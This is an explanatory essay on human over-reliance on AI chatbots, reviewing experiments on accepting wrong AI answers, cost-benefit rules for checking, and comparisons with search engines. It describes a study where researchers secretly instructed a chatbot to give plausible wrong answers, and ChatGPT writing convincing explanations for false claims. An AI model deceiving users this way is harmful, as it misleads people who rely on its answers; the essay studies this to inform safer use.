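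But the deadline did not make people use the chatbot more, or follow more of its wrong answers. Under time pressure, they opened it on 49.9% of questions and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 53.9% and 74.6% without the deadline. This counts against a simple version of the theory. However, when Shaw and Nave analyzed all the experiments together, they found that time pressure made people less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one. People under time pressure did both in 6.2% of the cases in which they opened the chatbot and it was wrong, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the deadline.

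The chatbot also protected people from the effects of the deadline when its answers were right. Under time pressure, people who used it at least twice correctly answered 71.3% of the questions it got right, but only 12.1% of those it got wrong. People who used it once or never answered 34.0% correctly overall, about the same as people who had no chatbot.

The third experiment gave some of its 450 participants reasons to think harder. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of wrong AI answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, which had neither rewards nor feedback.

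Working out d' in the same way for every group shows how unusual that improvement was:

| Experiment and group | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 72.3% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
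| Third, rewards and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

The negative figure means people under time pressure followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference may be due to chance, or to people running out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer.

The last row is the best evidence in these experiments that people's own thinking matters. This group rejected fewer of the chatbot's right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If feedback had only taught them that the chatbot was unreliable, they should have rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Because the group received both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Feedback may also have taught people that the questions contained traps, which would help them on these puzzles but not with a question about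 passports.

The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy among people given rewards and feedback. They answered 64.2% of questions correctly without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was set to give wrong answers, a gap of about 19 percentage points. In the control group, the gap was about 12 points. People who think harder get more questions right on their own, so they have more correct answers to lose. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made the gap smaller.

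Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by the chatbot's errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking were less easily misled, as were those who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test.

### How many of the accepted errors did the chatbot cause?

Shaw and Nave count it as surrender when someone opens the chatbot, gets a wrong answer and submits it. Across the experiments, people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer submitted it 73.2% of the time. But this measure is based on what people answered, not how they reached the answer. It would count someone who thought for a minute, settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree, but not someone who copied a correct answer without reading the question.

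The group without a chatbot allows a better estimate. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that was set to be wrong lowered scores by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. People opened it on only 52.8% of the questions where it was available. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, the whole loss comes from the questions on which people opened it, and their scores on those questions would have fallen by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). The assumption is reasonable, since people in the second experiment who seldom used the chatbot scored about as well as people without one.

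When people opened the AI assistant for a question, they accepted about 80% of its wrong answers. Only about a third of those acceptances (27 of the 80 percentage points) seem to have replaced a correct answer that the person would otherwise have given. That is still a large loss, but in most of the other cases people would probably have been wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer.

The choice of questions makes this overlap likely. Shaw and Nave planted errors in the chatbot's answers that people tend to make by themselves, so the chatbot often confirmed a first hunch. A chatbot that contradicted the hunch, or made a bizarre claim, might have prompted people to think. Shaw and Nave accept that their puzzles capture only one kind of reasoning and that results outside the laboratory may differ. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their larger claim that System 3 influences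 today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles can't establish that.

### Could wording or sensible trust explain the same results?

These experiments could also support the first view. The chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently and gave reasons for them, and no group saw the same answers in a curt or hesitant style. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat AI's "fluent, confident outputs" as authoritative. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some people only "10 cents" and others the same answer with GPT-4o's usual explanation. If both groups accepted it equally often, the finished answer would be enough to persuade people by itself.

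No one had to answer before consulting the chatbot either, though requiring this would test more directly whether a ready answer displaces judgment. Another test is to show people two answers that disagree, which restores some of what a list of links provides. The second view fits the finding that people almost stop answering "I don't know" when they can consult AI, but that finding could equally mean that they trust the AI.

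The third view, by contrast, is that participants trusted the chatbot because chatbots are usually right, and nothing warned them that this one would be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave hoped that the feedback in their third experiment would help to settle the matter, because people who were only responding to the chatbot's apparent accuracy should defer less once they saw it fail. People did defer less, but they still accepted 57.7% of its wrong answers. However, each person had the chatbot for only six questions, so the average includes early answers that people gave before they had reason to doubt it.

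In the first experiment, the chatbot helped people overall, although it was wrong half the time. People who had it got about 51% of all questions right, compared with 45.8% for those without it. Its right answers prevented mistakes people would have made, while many of its wrong answers matched mistakes they would have made anyway. The advantage disappeared when people had rewards and feedback. They scored 63.3% on the questions with the chatbot and 64.2% on the one question without it.

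Shaw and Nave grant that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the machine is better than the person. Whether it is the best policy depends on how often the machine errs. When half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, people who accept and reject answers at the rates in the first experiment judge about 56 in 100 correctly, and the warier group with the same d' judges 62 correctly. When five in 100 are wrong, the trusting group judges about 89 correctly, and the warier group still judges 62 correctly.

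## Third view: accepting most answers unchecked is reasonable

According to the third view, someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day is better off accepting nearly all the answers and putting up with an occasional mistake, as people do with bus timetables and weather forecasts. Most checks would only confirm that the chatbot was right.

If a chatbot gets one answer in twenty wrong, a user who misses 80% of the errors will accept only four wrong answers in every hundred. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm those errors do and how much work it would take to catch them.

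### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

Many researchers have blamed over-reliance on biases in human thinking, partly because people usually caught no more errors when an AI explained its suggestions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that following the explanation in earlier experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little to gain from reading it. They think people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not always consciously.

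They tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants didn't know its accuracy in advance, but they first practised with it and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was correct.

When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which they could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, a highlighted line showing the AI's route reduced over-reliance. A wrong route always ran through a wall, so people could spot it by following the line, which was much quicker than solving the maze. The line made no clear difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected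 it to help.

People accepted more wrong suggestions, however, when the route was harder to follow because the AI gave it in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing a line. When the drawn line turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted no wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw that version.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each maze they got right earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, they could give up part of their pay to see the AI's route. They gave up more for medium mazes than for small ones, and more when the route was drawn as a line than when it was given as written directions.

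Fluent or friendly wording does not easily explain these results, because the AI only named an exit or showed a route. The results also count against a strong form of the second view, because everyone had a ready-made answer, yet how often they accepted a wrong one depended on the effort and the reward. A defender of the second view could reply that the line showing the route made people think again about the maze.

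The mazes also suit the third view unusually well because anyone who followed the line could see an error, whereas a chatbot's reasons can look equally good whether its answer is right or wrong. People checked more when checking was easier or better paid, but showing that they checked the right amount would require a way to work out when a check is worth making.

### When a check is worth the time

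Four quantities matter. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, q the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. A check saves p × q × L on average, so it is worth making when

p × q × L > c

Suppose the chatbot is wrong 9% of the time, a check takes two minutes, and it catches 80% of errors. Someone who checks 1,000 answers spends 2,000 minutes and catches 72 of the 90 wrong ones, or one about every 28 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if an error would make her lose more than about 28 minutes, or something she values as much.

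The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | p | q | c | Loss at which checking starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9% | 80% | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| A less accurate chatbot | 15% | 80% | 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| A very accurate chatbot | 1% | 80% | 2 minutes | 250 minutes |
| A poor check, such as asking the same chatbot again | 9% | 20% | 2 minutes | 111 minutes |
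| A quick check, such as a glance at an official page | 9% | 80% | 10 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

Few wrong answers to everyday questions waste as much as 28 minutes of the user's time. A wrong answer about who directed a film, for example, usually has no consequences. But a wrong answer to the traveller's passport question easily could waste that much. If being turned away at the airport would delay her by eight hours, a two-minute check saves her about 35 minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile even if the chatbot gets only one such question in 190 wrong. So the third view justifies her general habit of accepting answers, but not her decision to accept this one.

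The same calculation helps interpret experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues normally paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a correct maze earns 50 cents, even a perfect check is worth only 10 cents, or half a minute of work at that rate. When a correct maze earns one cent, the check is worth less than a second, so participants who accepted wrong suggestions had little financial reason to check them. Where participants have nothing at stake, a high miss rate may partly reflect how little the answers matter to them.

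The rule makes the simplifying assumption that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that checking leads someone to reject 5% of right answers, perhaps because they find an outdated page, and that each of these mistakes wastes as much time as accepting a wrong answer. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than about 75 minutes, rather than 28. This makes checking less useful for people who are bad at it, even if they are conscientious.

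### How often AI answers are wrong

The 9% in the example comes from a test of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. The start-up Oumi ran the test for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

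That figure may be too high for ordinary searches. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and Google objected that they don't resemble what people search for. Google also pointed out that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original.

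In another respect, 9% may be too low, because Oumi scored only the answer to the question. A summary could give the right year for a museum's opening, add a false detail about its founder and still count as correct. An AI model scored the answers, and people checked only a small sample of its judgements. More than half of the correct summaries also cited pages that didn't fully support them, which makes checking harder.

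The traveller's question is more like a question about voting, since both depend on official rules that vary by place and sometimes change. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI tools tested on voters' questions. McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, reports that in October 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

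Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. No voters took part in the test, so it can't show how many people would have believed the errors.

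Other tests in 2026 counted errors differently. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voters' questions to six chatbots in June and compared the answers with official sources. They also looked for correct answers that left out something important, such as a step voters must take for officials to accept their ballots. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, described a Washington Post test that asked six chatbots to make guides for addresses in every US county. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a Forum AI study that looked for any factual error in an answer.

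| Source and test | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bot Mutiny, seven tools, October | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Bot Mutiny, seven tools, October | Any outdated or inaccurate answer on how to vote | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, six chatbots, June | An outdated or inaccurate answer in English | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, six chatbots, June | The same, plus incomplete or unclear answers | 29% |
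| Schaul and Duncan, six chatbots, October | The wrong congressional district, in guides that named one | 22% |
| Bloomberg Government, four chatbots, May | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

These figures are consistent with each other. A long answer has more chances to contain a mistake than a short one, and not every mistake would affect someone's vote. The error rate also depends on how often chatbots give no answer. In the Washington Post test, they named no congressional district 48% of the time, so only about 11% of all the guides named a wrong one.

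Some of the tests were also harder than ordinary use. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change, and they describe their results as typical of these riskier settings, not of the whole country. They also asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer differently on another try.

A high error rate doesn't by itself make a chatbot a bad choice, because people might do no better without one. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one interviewee thought a teacher would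 be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Their comparison was an informed guess, and neither Oumi's test nor the voting tests included people using ordinary search.

### When errors are rare, people may stop noticing them

Critics of the third view worry about what happens to people who accept answers for months without a problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. Operators get tired watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get little practice at the work they must suddenly take over when it does. They therefore need more training than before.

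Something similar could happen to the traveller. If she stops looking up passport rules herself, she may forget which websites are official and what the usual exceptions are. Checking would then take her longer and catch fewer errors. The cost-benefit rule treats p, q and c as independent, but if Bainbridge's argument applies here, a fall in p can eventually lower q and raise c.

Experiments on visual search show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner.

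A machine's steady performance can have a similar effect. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two tasks on a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. The problem disappeared when watching for faults was their only task. This suggests that they had moved their attention to the other tasks, which could be a sensible decision even though it made them miss failures.

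When errors are rarer, fewer can get through even if people miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 images, the people in the luggage task would miss about 35 tools if half the images contained one, but only three if 1% did. At 85% accuracy, 15 in 100 of Google's summaries are wrong, and someone who misses 60% of those errors accepts nine. At 91% accuracy, only nine are wrong, so she would have to miss all of them to accept as many.

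The improvement is easier to cancel if people were catching most errors to begin with:

| Miss rate at 85% accuracy | Errors accepted per 100 answers | Miss rate at 91% accuracy that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 | 50% |
| 60% | 9 | 100% |
| 80% | 12 | Impossible, since only 9 answers are wrong |

The people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment missed about 80% of the wrong answers, so for users like them, complacency could not cancel the gain. Complacency is a greater danger for careful users, such as a pharmacist who used to catch most errors and gradually stops checking.

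Counting errors could still give too favourable a picture, because some errors do far more harm than others. If the traveller comes to trust a chatbot on films and restaurants and then starts asking it about medicines, she may accept fewer errors in total but suffer more harm. The remaining errors might also be harder to spot than the ones developers have fixed.

### Does habitual use make people less critical?

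If relying on AI makes people complacent, heavy users should be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, using two randomized experiments with 338 college students and 563 online workers. They used a questionnaire to measure "learned dependency", their term for the habit of relying on AI to solve problems.

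Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half the participants got an accurate version, and the other half got one with errors planted in important medical details. The version with errors had them in three places for the students and six for the online workers. Participants then rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

In both experiments, people gave higher ratings after reading an accurate version. But those who depended more on AI gave higher ratings overall, and their ratings differed less between accurate and inaccurate versions. Among the online workers, the accurate version raised trust by about 0.20 points for a person of average dependency. This gap shrank by 0.46 points for each additional point on the dependency scale, so it would disappear for someone less than half a point above average. Bolding the altered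 passages made no significant difference.

This is weaker evidence for complacency than it first appears, because the researchers randomly assigned the errors and the bold type but not how much people depended on AI. Heavy use may make people less critical, but people who seldom notice errors may also use AI more because it seems to work well for them. To find out which comes first, an experimenter could give some people a chatbot that is almost always right and others one that often fails, then, after a few weeks, plant the same errors in both groups' answers.

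The ratings are also a problem. Two of the four items for the online workers were about trust in AI tools in general, and heavy users may agree with those whatever they have just read. Someone who already gives high ratings also has little room to rate an accurate text higher. The experiments don't show whether anyone would have followed the wrong instructions.

The results still pose a problem for the third view. Heavy users were worse at telling the versions apart even though the original instructions were on the same screen, which made checking about as easy as it could be. A defender could answer that participants had little reason to compare the instructions closely because they were for someone else's illness.

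### Knowing the odds for the question at hand

Even a user who perfectly weighs the effort of checking against its benefits needs to know p, the chance that an answer is wrong, and an average isn't enough because p varies by model and language. In the voting test, a two-minute check that catches 80% of errors would be worthwhile if an error wasted at least 25 minutes with ChatGPT, or at least seven and a half minutes with Claude. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 18% of the answers in Spanish were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12% in English.

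Readers can't see these differences in the writing, and they tend to misjudge how confident a model is. Some may not think about p at all. A New York Times passage in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* describes a worry that the average person may not realize the summaries need double-checking.

A precise error rate isn't always necessary. The traveller had so much to lose that checking was worthwhile at almost any plausible rate, while checking an answer about a film hardly ever is. It is harder to decide whether to check answers to questions in between, such as whether a shop will accept a return or which form a tax office requires, where an error might waste half an hour.

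People could learn p from experience, but the errors they notice are a biased sample. Someone given the wrong opening time for a shop will find out when the door is locked, but may never discover that a date in history was wrong. People who never check answers will therefore tend to overestimate the chatbot's accuracy. An occasional check is worth more than the rule implies, because it also helps them judge later answers.

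However, she would have to check many answers to learn much. Suppose she checks 20 answers about travel rules and finds no mistakes. Even if the chatbot were wrong 14% of the time, about the rate in the voting test, she would have a one-in-twenty chance of seeing 20 correct answers in a row. She would also learn little about how accurate it is on medicines or tax.

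## Do people miss more errors with AI answers than with search results?

The tests of voting answers and of Google's summaries didn't include anyone using ordinary search. In several other experiments, some people used an AI tool, others used a search engine or the original source, and everyone answered the same questions. On average, people with AI usually do about as well and finish sooner. In the few experiments that report results separately for questions the AI gets wrong, they do much worse on those questions.

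### One wrong figure in a choice between two cars

In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 online workers to imagine that they ran a city delivery service (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). In each of five tasks, they had to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used a link-based search engine built on Bing. Others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, which gave written answers without links and couldn't refer back to earlier questions.

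Someone using the search engine might look up each car's length and cargo space and then do the division, while people using the AI tool could ask for the whole comparison at once. The AI group took about 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for the search group. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four tasks, with an estimated 95% of choices correct in the AI group and 92% in the search group.

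For the last task, the researchers chose a pair of cars that included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because GPT-3.5 tended to get its cargo space wrong. The task called for the space with the back seats folded down, but the model often gave the figure for seats up, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. 93% of the search group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the people using AI.

It is tempting to read the 47% as the share of people who noticed the mistake. In fact, no one who received a wrong answer chose the right car:

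| Searches on the last task | People | Got a wrong answer and chose wrongly | Got a right answer and chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 0 | 11 |

All 27 people who saw the error missed it. The other 24 never saw it, mostly because of how they had asked. Most of the 23 had pasted the task's question straight into the tool, while the seven who got a right answer on their first try had tended to reword it. People who searched four or more times may have asked for one measurement of one car at a time, which would have let them avoid the error without knowing it existed.

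Nobody who got a wrong answer rephrased the question or looked up a single measurement to check it. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results about equally reliable, but the AI group enjoyed the experience much more (4.4 out of 5, against 3.1). In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful figures in colour led more people to ask again.

The gap of 46 percentage points doesn't measure the difference in ordinary use. The researchers picked a question that the model got wrong, but no matching question on which search results mislead people. They also paid everyone a flat $4, so participants who spent time double-checking earned nothing extra for it. Current AI search tools usually retrieve web pages before they answer and may no longer make this mistake.

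### An explanation or the passages behind it

In the SUV experiment, the groups had different information as well as different tools, because GPT-3.5 answered from its training while the search engine led to web pages. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave their groups much more similar information. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims were hard to judge because other people had written them to fool readers.

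For each claim, one group read ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked. Another group read a short explanation of whether the claim was true, which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, in summer 2023) had written from the same paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims.

People judged claims about equally well with the passages (73% correct) and with the explanations (74%), compared with 59% for people who saw only the claims. They worked faster with the explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

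The results look different once they are split by whether ChatGPT was right:

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

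People who read only ChatGPT's explanation accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. On those claims, their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of people with no help and 19 points lower than that of people given the passages.

The passages were not much help on those claims either. The ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed for nearly a fifth of all the claims, and ChatGPT erred more often on those claims. The missing evidence probably hurt both groups, but people who read the passages at least had a chance to notice that it was missing.

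The last column gives d' for every group, counting each judgment as agreeing or disagreeing with ChatGPT's verdict, even if the person never saw it. By this measure, the explanations for and against helped less than they seemed to. People who read both sides agreed with fewer wrong verdicts, but they also disagreed with more right ones, and their d' was almost the same as that of people who read a single explanation.

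Part of the problem was that ChatGPT could argue well for the false side. For example, it wrote one explanation supporting the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, and another that correctly ranked him fifth. Some readers believed the false explanation.

People who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation had the highest d', but they took the longest (2.7 minutes per claim) and weren't significantly more accurate than people who saw only the passages. With only 16 people in each group, the differences in d' between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance, though the drop to 35% is harder to attribute to chance.

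People's comments suggest why they accepted the errors. Many found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. That fits the first view. Others wrote that they knew nothing about the subject and so would trust ChatGPT, which is closer to the third view.

When people who saw only the explanation caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said that a claim about where a judge died and was buried was false, then gave details that showed it was true. A wrong but consistent explanation would not have given them this clue.

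### When people can skip the source

Readers in that experiment had no choice about what they saw. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), 917 people in the US and UK answered questions about short news and history videos, on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Everyone could choose whether to watch the videos, and about two-thirds could also ask a chatbot, built on Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the same videos.

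Participants answered three rounds of three questions. For some of those using a chatbot, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give plausible but wrong answers in the last round, and more than 90% of its answers in that round were wrong. A real assistant makes errors far less often.

In that round, people with the deceptive chatbot often answered without watching the part of the video that contained the answer. They did this for 45% of questions about videos under a minute long and 60% of questions about videos of one to five minutes. They got only about 20% of those questions right. People without a chatbot who skipped the relevant part scored about 30 percentage points higher, presumably by guessing or using what they already knew.

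The deceptive chatbot lowered people's accuracy by five to nine points when they had watched the relevant part, much less than when they had skipped it. The researchers didn't decide who watched and who skipped, so some of this difference may reflect how careful people were to begin with.

Skipping the video had been a good strategy until then. When people skipped the relevant part of a longer video, they got about 85% of questions right with the helpful chatbot and about 50% without one. They came to rely on the chatbot more, as the third view would predict. The share of questions they answered by asking it without watching the relevant part rose by 15 to 17 percentage points from the first round to the last.

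A few people became suspicious. With the shorter videos, people checked the video after asking the chatbot for about 16% of questions when the chatbot was deceptive, compared with 8% when it was helpful. But average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, including among people who had relied on false answers.

This experiment compared the chatbot with the original source, so it can't show how people would have done with a search engine. It does suggest that much of the harm from a wrong AI answer comes from people no longer looking at the source. That supports the second view, although people skipped the videos partly because skipping them had worked.

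### Medical questions

In those three experiments, the researchers chose the AI's errors, planted them or used claims written to mislead. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let the errors arise in real conversations. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might be the cause and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

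Three groups used chatbots, one running GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions, the chatbots on their own named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which people in all of them got right only about 43% of the time.

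Some of the loss came from users giving the chatbot incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the person's first message left out important details in 16 of them. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full description.

People were then barely able to tell the chatbot's right suggestions from its wrong ones. On average, a chatbot named about 2.2 possible conditions in a conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

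These results don't show how often people miss a chatbot's errors. Many people failed because they dropped a correct suggestion, which is under-reliance, and others because the chatbot never had the facts it needed. Small changes in wording could also change the answers a great deal. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

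The experiment also doesn't show why the control group named more relevant conditions. Perhaps health websites list several possible causes with their usual symptoms, which readers can compare with their own. All three chatbots are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that this will necessarily help users.

### Experiments in which AI users did as well or better

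In the largest direct comparison with a search engine, people did better with AI. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, had a representative sample of 1,526 Americans do practical search tasks with either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, even though they consulted fewer original web sources. Participants still said they preferred Google.

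*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing Chat, which adds citations to its answers, with ordinary Bing. Bing Chat reduced people's effort, and their feedback showed no loss of credibility. That feedback is weak evidence that people were as accurate with Bing Chat as with ordinary Bing, because people in the SUV experiment also gave high ratings to a tool that had just misled them.

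Earlier experiments in the US and UK, described by Møller and colleagues, also found that people gained about as much political knowledge from chatbots as from Google.

Simmich (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, found a more mixed pattern. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, used either Microsoft Copilot or Google to answer questions about local health services. Copilot is an AI search tool, and Simmich planted no errors. Average scores were close, at 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google, but the groups did well on different tasks:

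| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service that handles applications for aged care | 84% correct | 58% correct |
| List the conditions for a mobility allowance (out of 6) | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Give a correct helpline number | 64% correct | 79% correct |
| Find a nearby mental health centre, with its address | 53% correct | 69% correct |

Copilot's clearest advantage was on tasks involving gathering or summarizing rules. Google's users seemed to do better when they needed one exact detail, such as a phone number, though those two differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, one possible reason is that an official page usually displays its phone number, while a language model can easily produce a plausible wrong one.

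The scoring probably favoured Copilot. People earned points for correct information and lost none for false information, and the typical answer from the Copilot group was more than twice as long. Someone who copied out three real conditions for the allowance and two invented ones would have scored the same as someone who listed only the three real ones. However, the participants used a free version of Copilot, and the paid AI tools that Simmich tried beforehand were considerably more accurate.

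### Searching can also mislead

Search engines can also mislead people, so they are not a neutral standard. In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that searching online to check whether news is true can make people more likely to believe misinformation (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). One plausible reason is that someone who types in the wording of a false story may find other pages that repeat it. Agreement between pages is normally reassuring, but it means little if they all copied the same source.

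Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched the web. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people already found the videos hard to believe, so they may have searched more sceptically than someone who half believed a news story.

These results weaken the argument that a list of links protects people by showing them disagreement. Links can protect people this way only if the pages disagree and people notice. The facts in the SUV experiment were measurements that manufacturers publish, and few questions suit search better. An experiment on recent rumours might have shown a much smaller gap, or none.

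### How often AI can be wrong and still come out ahead

Most of these findings are consistent with each other once accuracy is measured separately for right and wrong AI answers. People accept most of what the AI tells them, so they do better with it when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Their average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

The figures from Si and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Compared with passages, explanations gained people eight percentage points when ChatGPT was right and cost them 19 when it was wrong. If w is the share of wrong explanations, the two methods are equally accurate when

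8 × (1 − w) = 19 × w

which gives a w of about 30%. If people kept accepting and rejecting explanations at the same rates, their accuracy would change with the AI's error rate like this:

| Share of explanations that are wrong | Correct judgments with explanations | Correct judgments with passages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 78% |
| 9% | 82% | 77% |
| 25% | 74% | 73% |
| 50% | 61% | 67% |

The 25% row matches the averages that Si and colleagues reported, and 9% is the error rate of Google's summaries in the February 2026 test. With a more accurate AI, people would thus do clearly better with explanations than with search results, instead of equally well, even if they got no better at spotting errors. This could be why people using ChatGPT did better than those using Google in the experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, though its published summary doesn't give ChatGPT's error rate.

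The break-even point is approximate, and the eight-point gain could be due to chance in such small groups. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. An experiment can show that AI users are more accurate overall without showing whether they miss more of the errors.

If the AI were wrong about nine of every 100 claims, people reading its explanations would make fewer mistakes in total than people reading passages. But they would misjudge about six of those nine claims, compared with four for people reading passages, so the passages could still be the better choice if mistakes on those nine did the most harm.

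### The missing experiment

None of these experiments quite answers the question for people using AI search today. A better one would use a current AI tool with working links, count the errors the tool makes on its own, and give the same questions to one group using the tool and another using link-based search. It would report each group's accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. Simmich came closest, but did not split the results this way.

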